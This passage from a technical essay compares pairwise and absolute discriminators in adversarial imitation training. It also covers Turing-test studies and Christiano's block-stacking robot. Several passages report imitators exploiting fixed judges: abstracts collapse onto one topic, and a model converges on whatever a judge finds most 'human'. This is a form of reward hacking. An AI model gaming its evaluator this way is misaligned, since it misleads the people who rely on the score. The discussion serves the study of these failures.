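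Training with RARO was slower than training with a verifier. Each step took 15 percent longer on Countdown and 32 percent longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown because the discriminator had to learn its task first.

### How firm the evidence for pairing is

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time and training the smallest model on DeepMath. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which they estimated by resampling the 635 test problems. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the errors of the two versions are independent.

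| Version | Accuracy | Loss compared with full RARO | Loss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 | – | – |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| No tie option | 38.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| No pairing (absolute discriminator) | 36.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| No reasoning by the discriminator | 35.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| No store of earlier answers | 35.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

The 4.4 points for pairing correspond to 28 of the 635 problems. The 95 percent interval for removing pairing runs from a loss of 9.7 points to a gain of 0.9, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Both versions answered the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could give stronger evidence. If their results differed on only 150 problems, for example, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors.

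These figures don't include the variation between training runs, which can be large in adversarial training. In a separate test, five runs of the full method with different tie rewards scored between 40.2 and 42.0 percent on the validation problems. That range is only a rough guide to the variation, but it is much smaller than the 4.4-point difference, which makes luck in a single run a less likely explanation. Nobody has repeated the absolute version, though, and it may be less stable.

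The comparison also changes two things at once. The absolute discriminator, as Cai and colleagues define it, has only two possible verdicts, so removing the pair also removes the tie. The version with pairs but no tie scored 38.6 percent, only 1.7 points (0.6 standard errors) above the absolute version. Much of the benefit attributed to pairing may therefore come from allowing ties.

The absolute version scored 7.3 points above the untrained model and slightly below the best alternative method. Full RARO improved on the untrained model by 11.7 points.

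The removals affected training in different ways:

- **No pairing.** The imitator's reward fluctuated much more from step to step.
- **No tie option.** Accuracy was lower, but the paper describes no particular breakdown.
- **No store of earlier answers.** After about 300 steps, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely. The imitator seemed to cycle through tricks that the discriminator had forgotten, until the discriminator declared every pair a tie.
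- **No reasoning by the discriminator.** The discriminator again declared only ties, and the imitator stopped improving.

The reported accuracies come from each version's best checkpoint on the validation problems, so a version that improved and later collapsed can still have a respectable score. The table therefore understates the differences in stability.

### The expert's answer as an answer key

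In mathematics, RARO's reward can become a scaled version of a verifier's reward if the discriminator is reliable. When the imitator's answer matches the expert's, the discriminator can't distinguish them, so it declares a tie and the imitator receives 0.6. When the imitator's answer is wrong, the discriminator picks the expert's and the imitator receives 0. An imitator that answers correctly in a fraction c of its attempts therefore receives 0.6c on average. Within a group of attempts, GRPO reinforces the same ones as it would with a true verifier.

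Pairing might then help because it makes the right answer available to the discriminator, rather than because of the comparison itself. An ordinary verifier for DeepMath also uses the right answer, since it checks whether the imitator's answer agrees with it. The smallest model reached 50.9 percent with this verifier, where the right answer is marked, and 41.3 percent with RARO, where the discriminator had to identify it.

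The discriminator's reward was also far from a perfect verifier's. After about 150 steps, it labeled roughly 70 percent of comparisons as ties, although the trained model solved only 41 percent of the test problems. Unless the model did much better on its training problems, many ties involved a wrong answer, which received the same reward as a correct one.

Other evidence suggests the discriminator learned to do more than look for agreement. In the published example from DeepMath, it calculated an integral itself, got π, and chose the answer that matched. In the Countdown example, it evaluated both expressions and got 24 for one and 87 for the other. It could have rejected the second without seeing the first. Countdown problems can also have several solutions, so a correct expression needn't match the expert's. RARO came closest to the verifier on this task, where an answer key is least useful.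 But the paper didn't test the absolute version on Countdown, so we don't know how much pairing contributed there.

Cai and colleagues also used the discriminator after training, when no expert answer was available. The imitator wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the discriminator compared them in a knockout tournament. On DeepMath, this raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 percent for the largest model and from 41.6 to 53.6 percent for the smallest. Picking answers at random would have left accuracy unchanged, so the discriminator could identify better answers without an expert answer for comparison.

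The expert's answer probably helped during training, but the experiments can't separate the benefit of having a reference from the benefit of comparing two answers. A cleaner test would need at least two expert answers to each question. The discriminator could then receive one, labeled as a reference, and judge whether a single other answer came from an expert or the imitator. If this worked as well as RARO, the reference would explain the gain.

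### What the poems add

Two good poems on the same prompt may have hardly a word in common, so the discriminator can't judge the imitator's poem by whether it matches the expert's. The largest model's rise from 1.2 to 25.0 percent therefore shows that RARO can work without an answer key. The ablations cover only mathematics, so we can't tell whether pairing caused the rise.

The imitator's poems are also far from matching the experts'. If both came from the same distribution, each side would win half of the comparisons. GPT-5 preferred the expert's poem in 75 percent of pairs, so a judge could identify the expert's poem that often just by choosing the better one. This accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the two orderings of a pair, and hence at least 0.25 between the two distributions of poems, averaged over prompts. The real difference may be much larger,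 since a judge looking for signs of machine writing could do better than one judging quality.

A win rate of 50 percent wouldn't prove a match either, because the win rate, like GPT-4o's ratings of GAD, measures quality but not variety. Cai and colleagues also asked the discriminator to act as an expert critic of poetry, so it started with an idea of quality and also learned to recognize the experts' work.

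Training was less stable with poems. Both roles' rewards and the validation score oscillated, though the validation score rose overall. The knockout tournament also helped less than in mathematics. It left the largest model's win rate at 25.0 percent and raised its quality score only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The discriminator had apparently learned little about which of the imitator's own poems GPT-5 would prefer. In the published example of its reasoning about poems, much of the explanation is barely coherent.

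### Absolute discriminators that read the reasoning

About a month before RARO, *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applied an absolute discriminator to mathematical reasoning. Its demonstrations include the experts' reasoning as well as their answers. At every token, the discriminator estimates the probability that the text comes from an expert, and the logit of that probability is the imitator's reward. Scoring every token can show where a solution goes wrong, but it also gives the discriminator many differences in style to exploit.

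They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with solutions written by people. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. One column shows results with the Wasserstein GAN loss instead of cross-entropy. Jolicoeur-Martineau counted this loss as relativistic because it is the difference between average scores.

| Imitator | Supervised copying | Cross-entropy | Wasserstein loss | Reward for correct answers |
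|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 54 | 51 | 58 | 80 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 55 | 32 | 17 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67 | 71 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 55 | 49 | 33 | 73 |

The absolute discriminator beat supervised copying for only one of the four models. Subtracting scores didn't make it more reliable, since the Wasserstein loss did worse in three cases. This is only weak evidence against relativistic losses in general, because the Wasserstein loss is linear and so doesn't limit the influence of extreme scores.

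Training the discriminator to reject altered solutions helped much more. Fanconi and colleagues took solutions by experts and by the imitator and changed numbers or signs or replaced the final answer. For the largest Llama model, accuracy was 49 percent with these altered solutions and 31 percent without them. An altered expert solution keeps the expert's style but contains a mistake, so the discriminator can't reject it on style alone. The expert's work serves as a reference here too, but the discriminator never compares two solutions side by side.

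These results don't show that reading the two answers together, as RARO's discriminator does, is better. Fanconi and colleagues used discriminators that were smaller than the imitators and produced no reasoning. Their discriminators also judged whole solutions, while RARO's receives only final answers.

### A larger absolute discriminator

The strongest evidence that pairing isn't necessary comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026). It trained imitators with a separate absolute discriminator, which could be much larger than the imitator. The discriminator receives a question and one final answer, and the imitator's only reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration.

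This design avoids the random verdicts that troubled the absolute version of RARO. Damani and colleagues, who use the same probability as part of their reward, show that its average under an ideal discriminator depends on the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Written out with p for the demonstrations and q for the imitator, the average is

Σ q(x) · p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) = ½ − ¼ Σ (p(x) − q(x))²/(p(x) + q(x)).

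The average is highest, at one half, when p = q. Like −log(1 − D), this reward limits the penalty for a single mismatch, which may help when the imitator can't match the experts exactly.

Bou and colleagues used three tasks with checkable answers: multiplying four-digit numbers, solving a programming version of Countdown, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The table shows scores out of 100, which for Countdown include partial credit for readable but wrong programs.

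| Task | Supervised copying | True verifier | Discriminator as large as the imitator | Largest discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 |
| Countdown | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

With the largest discriminator, the method matched the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, although it trained for longer. When all attempts at a question are wrong, a verifier gives no useful signal, but a discriminator can still rank some above others. Supervised copying did best on chemical formulas, a task that may need little explicit reasoning.

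On multiplication problems, the discriminator's accuracy fell toward 50 percent as the imitator improved, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors. An absolute discriminator can therefore remain informative even when its accuracy is close to chance.

The answer-key explanation may apply here in another form, since a large discriminator might have memorized many of the correct products instead of learning to check multiplication. The imitator worked through the same 20,000 problems about 19 times, and the discriminator repeatedly saw the correct products as demonstrations. Using new problems throughout training would show which it had done.

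The results of RARO and of Bou and colleagues are compatible if comparison with an expert answer mainly helps discriminators that are too weak to judge an answer without one. But the two methods also differ in their models, their tasks and whether the discriminator reasons. A test of this explanation would need to add an expert answer to the discriminator's input at several model sizes and leave everything else unchanged.

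Bou and colleagues did try one pairwise discriminator, on abstracts of biomedical papers. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, without training it further, a real abstract and a generated one, and asked it to pick the real one. The imitator learned to win these comparisons, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With an absolute discriminator that kept learning, the abstracts covered biomedical topics and stayed varied. The two discriminators also differed in whether they kept learning, so the result is weak evidence about pairing itself. It does show that an imitator can exploit a fixed judge even when the judge has a real example for comparison.

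For their last test, they trained a model to write abstracts of grant proposals from the title alone, again with an absolute discriminator. Judges saw a real and a generated abstract side by side and had to pick the generated one. Five AI models chose wrongly in 35 percent of cases on average, compared with at most 4 percent before training. Human judges who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate chose wrongly in 55 percent of cases, which is consistent with guessing. But they had already chosen wrongly in 44 percent of cases before the adversarial training, and the uncertainty is about 9 points, so the improvement is much less certain for human judges than for AI judges.

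## People as the discriminator: one-at-a-time and side-by-side Turing tests

The biomedical judges who compared real and generated grant abstracts acted as a pairwise discriminator. The best-known task of this kind is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine (the imitator) at the same time. Both try to convince the judge that they are human, and the judge decides which one is. Many researchers use a simpler two-party version, in which the judge acts as an absolute discriminator, talking to one partner and deciding whether it is a human or a machine.

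Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, and some later writers took this as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure was a prediction and not part of the test. Recent studies mostly test whether judges do better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

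### What a second conversation is worth

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, predicts how much a side-by-side comparison should help the judge. Suppose each conversation leaves the judge with an impression x of how human the partner seems. For machines, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For people, x has the same distribution except that its mean is d′, which measures the judge's sensitivity.

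With equal numbers of people and machines, the best rule for a single conversation is to answer "human" when x is above d′/2. For a pair, it is to choose the partner with the higher x. If the two impressions are independent, their difference has mean d′ and standard deviation √2. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chances of being right are

one conversation: Φ(d′/2),

a pair: Φ(d′/√2).

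If d′ = 1, the judge is right 69 percent of the time with one conversation and 76 percent with a pair. Under these assumptions, the log density ratio rises steadily with x, so a judge who picks the conversation with the higher x makes the same choice as an ideal pairwise discriminator.

The 69 percent figure also depends on the judge having no general tendency to give one answer. If the same judge leans toward "human" and gives that answer whenever x is above −0.5, the judge recognizes 93 percent of people but only 31 percent of machines, and average accuracy falls to 62 percent. When the judge compares a pair, this leaning adds the same amount to both impressions and cancels, like the unknown constant in a pairwise score, so accuracy stays at 76 percent.

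### GPT-4 on its own

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a two-party test with 500 participants, each of whom played once. Some played the human partner, and the rest were judges, who talked for five minutes with a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The prompt for both GPT models described a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously.

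Judges thought GPT-4 was human in 54 percent of conversations, compared with 50 percent for GPT-3.5, 22 percent for ELIZA and 67 percent for actual people. Jones and Bergen concluded that GPT-4 had passed, because its rate didn't differ significantly from 50 percent while ELIZA's was clearly lower.

But judges took people for human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Under the model above, the two rates give a d′ of 0.34 and a bias toward answering "human". Without that bias, equally sensitive judges would have taken GPT-4 for a human only 43 percent of the time. GPT-4's rate of about one half was therefore due to both the judges' low sensitivity and their bias.

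The same inclination appears in two other studies. In "Human or Not?", an online game with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats, players correctly identified their partner in 68 percent of all games but only 60 percent of games against a bot. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) found that people correctly identified 61 percent of human texts and 53 percent of AI texts. A machine's pass rate in a two-party test is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate for people in the same test.

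### GPT-4.5 beside a person

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) used Turing's original design. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants from the online platform Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. Judges talked to the human and the model on a split screen for up to five minutes. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

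Every language model was told that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Some also received a persona prompt, which described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a further study, 205 Prolific participants played 15-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human.

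| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across the two five-minute groups, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games with the persona prompt and about a third without it. The students were more accurate than the Prolific judges against every machine, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and current slang. They still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students more than two thirds of the time.

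### Does pairing help as much as predicted?

Three sets of results include figures for both single and paired judgments. Jones and Bergen's two-party results for ELIZA imply a d′ of 1.21, which can be compared with ELIZA's results in the five-minute three-party test. Chein and colleagues measured an average d′ of 0.40 on single texts, then gave people pairs of social media comments. The third set comes from GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, ran it on 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test.

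| Judge and material | Right on single items | Predicted for pairs | Right on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging ELIZA | 72.5% | 80% | 77% |
| GPTZero judging chat transcripts | 77% | 86% | 89% |
| People judging online writing | 57% | 61% | 78% |

The GPTZero comparison is the cleanest because the program and transcripts were the same in both conditions. Its gain is close to the prediction. For ELIZA, the judges and instructions differed between the two tests. The large gain in the last row probably comes more from the material than from pairing, since the single items were articles and posts and the pairs were comments. Pairing would explain only about 4 of the 21 points.

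*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) tested one small language model in both one-at-a-time and side-by-side Turing tests. Without a persona prompt, 68 percent of judges identified the model in the one-at-a-time test and 93 percent in the side-by-side test. With a persona prompt, 44 and 71 percent did. For an unbiased judge, pairing alone would have raised 68 percent to only 75. But the side-by-side test also lasted five minutes instead of two, included a quiz on the instructions, and paid both the judge and the human partner a bonus for a correct answer. Because of these differences and the small samples (29 to 41 judges per version), the results can't isolate the effect of pairing.

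### Longer games and stricter rules

Critics have argued that five minutes is too short. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran a three-party game without a time limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. Participants typically needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin called it premature to claim that language models had passed the test.

The 15-minute games suggest that time isn't the main explanation. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the short games and still couldn't pick out the person. Llama's win rate among Prolific participants was 9 points lower than in the five-minute games, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. GPT-5's win rate was lower than GPT-4.5's had been, but the change of model could explain that. Temtsin's experiment used a GPT-4 model, and the difference in models and prompts may matter more than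 the length of the game. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people had to identify which of two group discussions was human, also found no significant overall effect of length.

The result has also held up in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges played 36 games, and their final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That is too few games to rule out a moderate ability to tell people from machines.

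Rahimov and colleagues also object to how Jones and Bergen ran the three-party test. Participants switched between judging and being judged, no quiz checked that they had understood the rules, and accurate judges earned no bonus. They take ELIZA's success in almost a quarter of games as a sign that something was wrong. Careless judging could explain a win rate near 50 percent, since guessing pulls every rate toward one half, but it can't explain 73 percent on its own.

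### What a rate far above 50 percent means

As with RARO's poems, an imitator that perfectly matched people would win exactly half of its games, whatever the judge believed. A win rate of 73 percent is therefore evidence of a mismatch, just as 27 percent would be.

A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 with the persona would have been right 73 percent of the time. The judges were right about ELIZA 77 percent of the time. By this measure, GPT-4.5 was almost as easy to tell from people as ELIZA, but the judges usually mistook it for a person. They couldn't have exploited this by reversing all their answers, because they didn't know which machine they were facing.

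Rahimov and colleagues argue that if a machine is judged human more than 50 percent of the time, the experiment went wrong. Jones and Bergen offer a better explanation, which is that the test measures how well each partner fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Seeing the partners side by side makes differences easier to notice, but the judge still needs such an idea to decide which partner is human. Pairing therefore cancels a general bias toward answering "human" without correcting mistaken beliefs about what people are like.

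The judges' reasons support this. They mentioned linguistic style most often, and some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be rude or sarcastic. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), judges who only read transcripts of earlier tests were also more likely to call GPT-4 human than they were to call actual people human.

Jones and Bergen add that some people may regularly seem more convincingly human than others, so a machine could exceed 50 percent by resembling an especially convincing person. Each conversation would then be realistic, but the machine would still be mode dropping if it played the same introverted 19-year-old every time. They also suggest that the human partners might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if given the same instructions.

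### Training against a judge who never learns

Suppose people write casually in 60 percent of conversations and formally in 40 percent. A judge believes that machines write formally, so the judge always picks the casual partner and guesses when both write alike. If the imitator writes casually with probability t, it wins with probability

0.4t + ½(0.6t + 0.4(1 − t)) = 0.2 + 0.5t.

At t = 0.6 the imitator matches people and wins half of its games. Training that rewards winning pushes t up to 1, where the imitator wins 70 percent of its games and never writes formally. With more kinds of behavior, the win rate is still an average over what the imitator produces, so the best strategy is to produce only the kind that wins most often. The imitator therefore converges on the behavior the judge finds most convincingly human, unless something else in the training preserves variety. GAD's imitator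 failed in a similar way when its discriminator was frozen.

A judge who learned the true answers would notice that every formal partner had been human and start picking the formal partner as the human. The imitator would then do better by writing formally more often. The judge would have nothing left to learn only at t = 0.6.

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained language models against a fixed score of this kind. They used GPT-5 to rate transcripts from the three-party test on 16 traits, such as brief and casual replies, typing mistakes and playful humor, then weighted the traits to best separate people from machines. They fitted the weights to the partners' true identities, so the score didn't inherit the human judges' mistakes. GPT-5 had proposed all the traits as signs of humanness, yet slang, emojis and humor received negative weights. This may be because the persona-prompted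 machines overused them, although weights on overlapping traits are hard to interpret individually.

They then had several models write medical conversations, ranked these by the score, and trained seven open models to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The score rose for all seven. In the 14-billion-parameter model that they examined closely, replies became briefer and varied less in several traits, including brevity, follow-up questions and direct answers about oneself. People playing a doctor judged which model was more humanlike in 326 comparisons. This model won 62 percent of its comparisons, the same model before this training won 54 percent, and GPT-4o-mini won 34 percent. No comparison included a real person's replies, so the results can't show whether the model had become more humanlike than humans. One would expect training on a fixed score to reduce variation.

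### Judges who learn, and trained detectors

Feedback can correct a judge's idea of how AI and human writing differ. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts each, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. For each pair, GPT-4o continued an existing text from its first 500 words, and the human text came from the rest of the original. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who didn't.

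Only the group with feedback improved during the experiment. Without feedback, some participants were consistently wrong, and accuracy fell below 50 percent on the answers they felt surest about. They tended to assume that AI writes in a stiff, formal style. Both groups saw the texts side by side, so comparison alone didn't correct this assumption. Jones and Bergen's judges received no feedback between rounds either.

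Software can learn from far more examples than a human judge can. On the transcripts that Hager and colleagues used, human judges were right 55 percent of the time. A small language model trained on some of the labeled transcripts was right 78 percent of the time on the others, so the conversations differed in ways that most judges missed. A classifier based only on word frequencies did no better than guessing.

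The persona prompt misled other judges besides people. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are general language models with no special training for the task.

| Judge | Machines without persona | Machines with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero was about as accurate with the persona as without it, but it identified ELIZA in only 59 percent of pairs, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general. It may also have had an advantage over the human judges, because its makers could have trained it on output from the models in the test.

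Having correctly labeled examples may matter more than comparing transcripts side by side. When Hasan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose between two transcripts, it was right 65 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 77 percent when GPT-5 rated each transcript separately on the team's full list of 32 traits and a simple formula, fitted to other labeled transcripts, combined the ratings.

An untrained AI judge can be worse than people at telling humans from machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested both on spoken conversations. Human judges were right 73 percent of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45 percent. Several of the models labeled nearly everything human, so training an imitator to satisfy one of them would have done little to make it sound like a person.

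## The block-stacking robot: what the best imperfect imitation is

The language models in those Turing tests could write any message that a person could type, so an exact match with people was at least possible. A robot with weaker motors or stiffer joints than a person may be unable to match human movement exactly, however long it trains. The meaning of "imitate as closely as possible" then depends on the measure of closeness, and some common measures give absurd results.

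The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He was assessing a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does the same. Its main attraction is safety, because it would never do anything the user wouldn't. He thought several obvious objections to the idea could be answered. If people are bad at a task, for instance, the system could imitate a person who has help from another AI. But even a machine that surpasses people in many ways may be unable to match them in others.

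### A robot that stacks too slowly

In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 percent of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Christiano argues that, by many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

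The claim is easy to check because there are only three outcomes. We treat the robot's failures as identical to the person's, and write t for the share of trials in which the robot fails.

| Outcome | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fast success | 0.95 | 0 |
| Slow success | 0 | 1 − t |
| Failure | 0.05 | t |

An ideal absolute discriminator labels every fast success as the person's and every slow success as the robot's. It can be wrong only on failures, which it attributes to whichever of the two fails more often. With equal numbers of trials from each, it is right with probability 1 − ½ min(0.05, t).

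An ideal pairwise discriminator is given one trial from each. If either trial succeeds, it can tell which is which, so it has to guess only when both fail. Both fail with probability 0.05t, and a guess is right half the time, so the discriminator is right with probability 1 − 0.025t.

In the next table, p is the person's distribution and q is the robot's.

| Robot's failure rate t | Absolute hit rate | Pairwise hit rate | Jensen-Shannon divergence | KL(q‖p) |
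|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.693 | Infinite |
| 5% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 0.658 | Infinite |
| 50% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 0.609 | Infinite |
| 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.593 | 3.00 |

Measured by the absolute hit rate, a robot that copies the person's failure rate is exactly as convincing as one that always fails. Once the robot fails more often than the person, the discriminator labels every failure as the robot's. It is then wrong only when the person fails, so further failures by the robot don't add errors. When the discriminator compares pairs, each extra robot failure makes it more likely that the robot and the person both fail in the same pair, so always failing is the only optimum.

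Christiano's three measures are how often the robot and the person do the same thing, the KL divergence, and how hard it is to tell them apart. If the trials are independent, the two do the same thing with probability 0.05t, which is highest when the robot always fails. KL(q‖p) is log 20 if the robot always fails and infinite otherwise. KL(p‖q) is always infinite because the robot never stacks quickly. So the calculation supports him, apart from the tie in the absolute hit rate.

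That tie rarely matters in training, because most absolute discriminators output a probability instead of a binary label. The best estimate of the probability that an outcome came from the person is 0.05/(0.05 + t) for a failure and 0 for a slow success. Even when the robot always fails, a failure gets 0.048 and so earns more reward than a slow success. The slope of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ½ log(t/(t + 0.05)), which is negative for every t, so the divergence falls as the robot fails more often. A pairwise score also ranks a failure above a slow success.

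The two kinds of discriminator lead to different behavior only if the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, as in the absolute version of RARO. An ideal absolute discriminator would reward failures until the robot failed 5 percent of the time. Beyond that point it would reward nothing, so the robot would have no reason to fail more or less often. RARO's pairwise discriminator would output a tie whenever the robot and the human both failed, so failing would earn 0.6 in 5 percent of trials. Slow success would earn nothing, so the robot would learn to fail every time.

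### Why no density ratio can help

Choosing a different f-divergence doesn't help. Every f-divergence has the form

D = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where f is a convex function. Fast successes contribute a fixed amount in the block example, and the other two outcomes contribute

(1 − t) f(0) + t f(0.05/t).

The derivative with respect to t is f(u) − u f′(u) − f(0), where u = 0.05/t. The first two terms are the height at which the tangent to f at u crosses the vertical axis. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this height is at most f(0), and the derivative is never positive. Failing more often therefore can't increase the divergence, as long as the divergence is finite. Total variation is the borderline case, where raising the failure rate above 5 percent leaves the divergence unchanged.

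Always failing would be the only choice with a finite KL(q‖p) even if the person failed only once in a million trials. If the person also stacked slowly in one trial out of 1,000 and failed in 50, the best robot by this measure would fail in 50 of every 51 trials, because it would keep the person's proportions among the outcomes it can produce.

These measures fail because a density ratio doesn't reflect how closely a behavior resembles the person's. Stacking the blocks slowly has a ratio of zero, and so would throwing them across the room, because the person does neither.

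### What the discriminator can see and what it treats as similar

The Wasserstein distance does take account of how closely outcomes resemble each other. Suppose that a slow success is at distance 1 from a fast one, and a failure is at distance 5 from a fast success. If a robot fails in 5 percent of trials, its failures match the person's exactly, and its slow successes put it at a total distance of 0.95. A robot that always fails is at a distance of 4.75, because 95 percent of its failures have to be matched to fast successes. Failing less than 5 percent of the time also gives a distance above 0.95, because some slow successes then have to be matched to the person's failures. The best robot therefore fails exactly as often as the person.

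But if no one chooses these costs, the discriminator's input will determine them. If the discriminator compares videos frame by frame, a quick collapse may be closer to a three-second success than a ten-second success is. Swapping the two costs makes always failing the best choice again, with a cost of 0.95, compared with 4.75 for a robot that fails 5 percent of the time.

Another remedy is to hide the robot's speed from the discriminator. If the discriminator's only input is whether the blocks ended up stacked, a robot that fails in 5 percent of trials matches the person perfectly, and neither kind of discriminator can do better than chance. Similarly, RARO hides the reasoning from its discriminator, and Orsini and colleagues hid the actions from theirs.

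Hiding the speed partially helps too. Suppose the discriminator mistakes a fast success for a slow one, or a slow one for a fast one, with probability e. The failure rate that minimizes KL(q‖p) then satisfies

t/(1 − t) = (0.05/0.95) · ((1 − e)/e)^(1 − 2e).

| How often the discriminator misreads the speed | Best failure rate for the robot |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 23% |
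| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% |

In this example, what the discriminator can see and what it treats as similar matter far more than whether it compares.

Neither remedy gives the robot's owner quite what they want. Christiano says the right emulation is to stack the blocks slowly but successfully, which the person never does. A robot that matches the person's success rate still fails in 5 percent of trials, and if it could stack reliably, it would have to knock some piles over deliberately.

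### A driver with two ways past an obstacle

KL(q‖p) performs badly with the blocks, but in other cases it is the safer choice. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The imitator's steering follows a single bell curve of fixed width, so it can't reproduce both.

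Suppose the driver passes the obstacle on each side half the time, and each path lies three standard deviations from it. The imitator's curve is as wide as each of the driver's two curves.

| Center of the imitator's path | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| One of the driver's two paths | 8.3 | 0.7 |

Supervised copying, which minimizes KL(p‖q), averages the two paths and steers into the obstacle. Minimizing KL(q‖p) leads the imitator to pick one side and ignore the other, as GAD's imitator did in its toy test. Ke and colleagues argue that this is often good enough, since a car needs only one safe way past the obstacle.

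The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimizes, can favor either behavior. In the smallest test by Ke and colleagues, the demonstrator chose equally between two actions. The imitator could always take the first, always take the second, or mix both with a third action that the demonstrator never took. They calculated that KL(q‖p) favored a single action and KL(p‖q) favored the mixture. A short calculation shows that the Jensen-Shannon divergence favors the mixture if the imitator takes the third action less than half the time. If the third action means hitting the obstacle, GAIL's objective can favor an imitator that crashes in 40 percent of attempts over one that always passes safely on the left.

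Ke and colleagues found the same pattern on a small grid with an undesirable square in the middle. Their larger tests, on simulated robots, used trained programs with only one way of moving, so those tests provide no evidence about choosing between modes.

Minimizing KL(q‖p) restricts an imitator to things the demonstrator does. This works well for the car, because the car can follow either of the driver's safe paths. It works badly for the block-stacking robot, because failing is the only thing the person does that the robot can also do.

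The copycat is supposed never to do anything its user wouldn't do. The robot that always fails meets this standard but is useless, while the car that steers into the obstacle violates it even though it was trained to imitate. Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will meet the standard when it can't imitate the user exactly, because the outcome depends on how it approximates the user's behavior.

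In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced supervised learner, trained to imitate people, could cause human extinction. The block example concerns imitators too limited to match people, and it isn't one of the six.

### Guarantees based on matching averages

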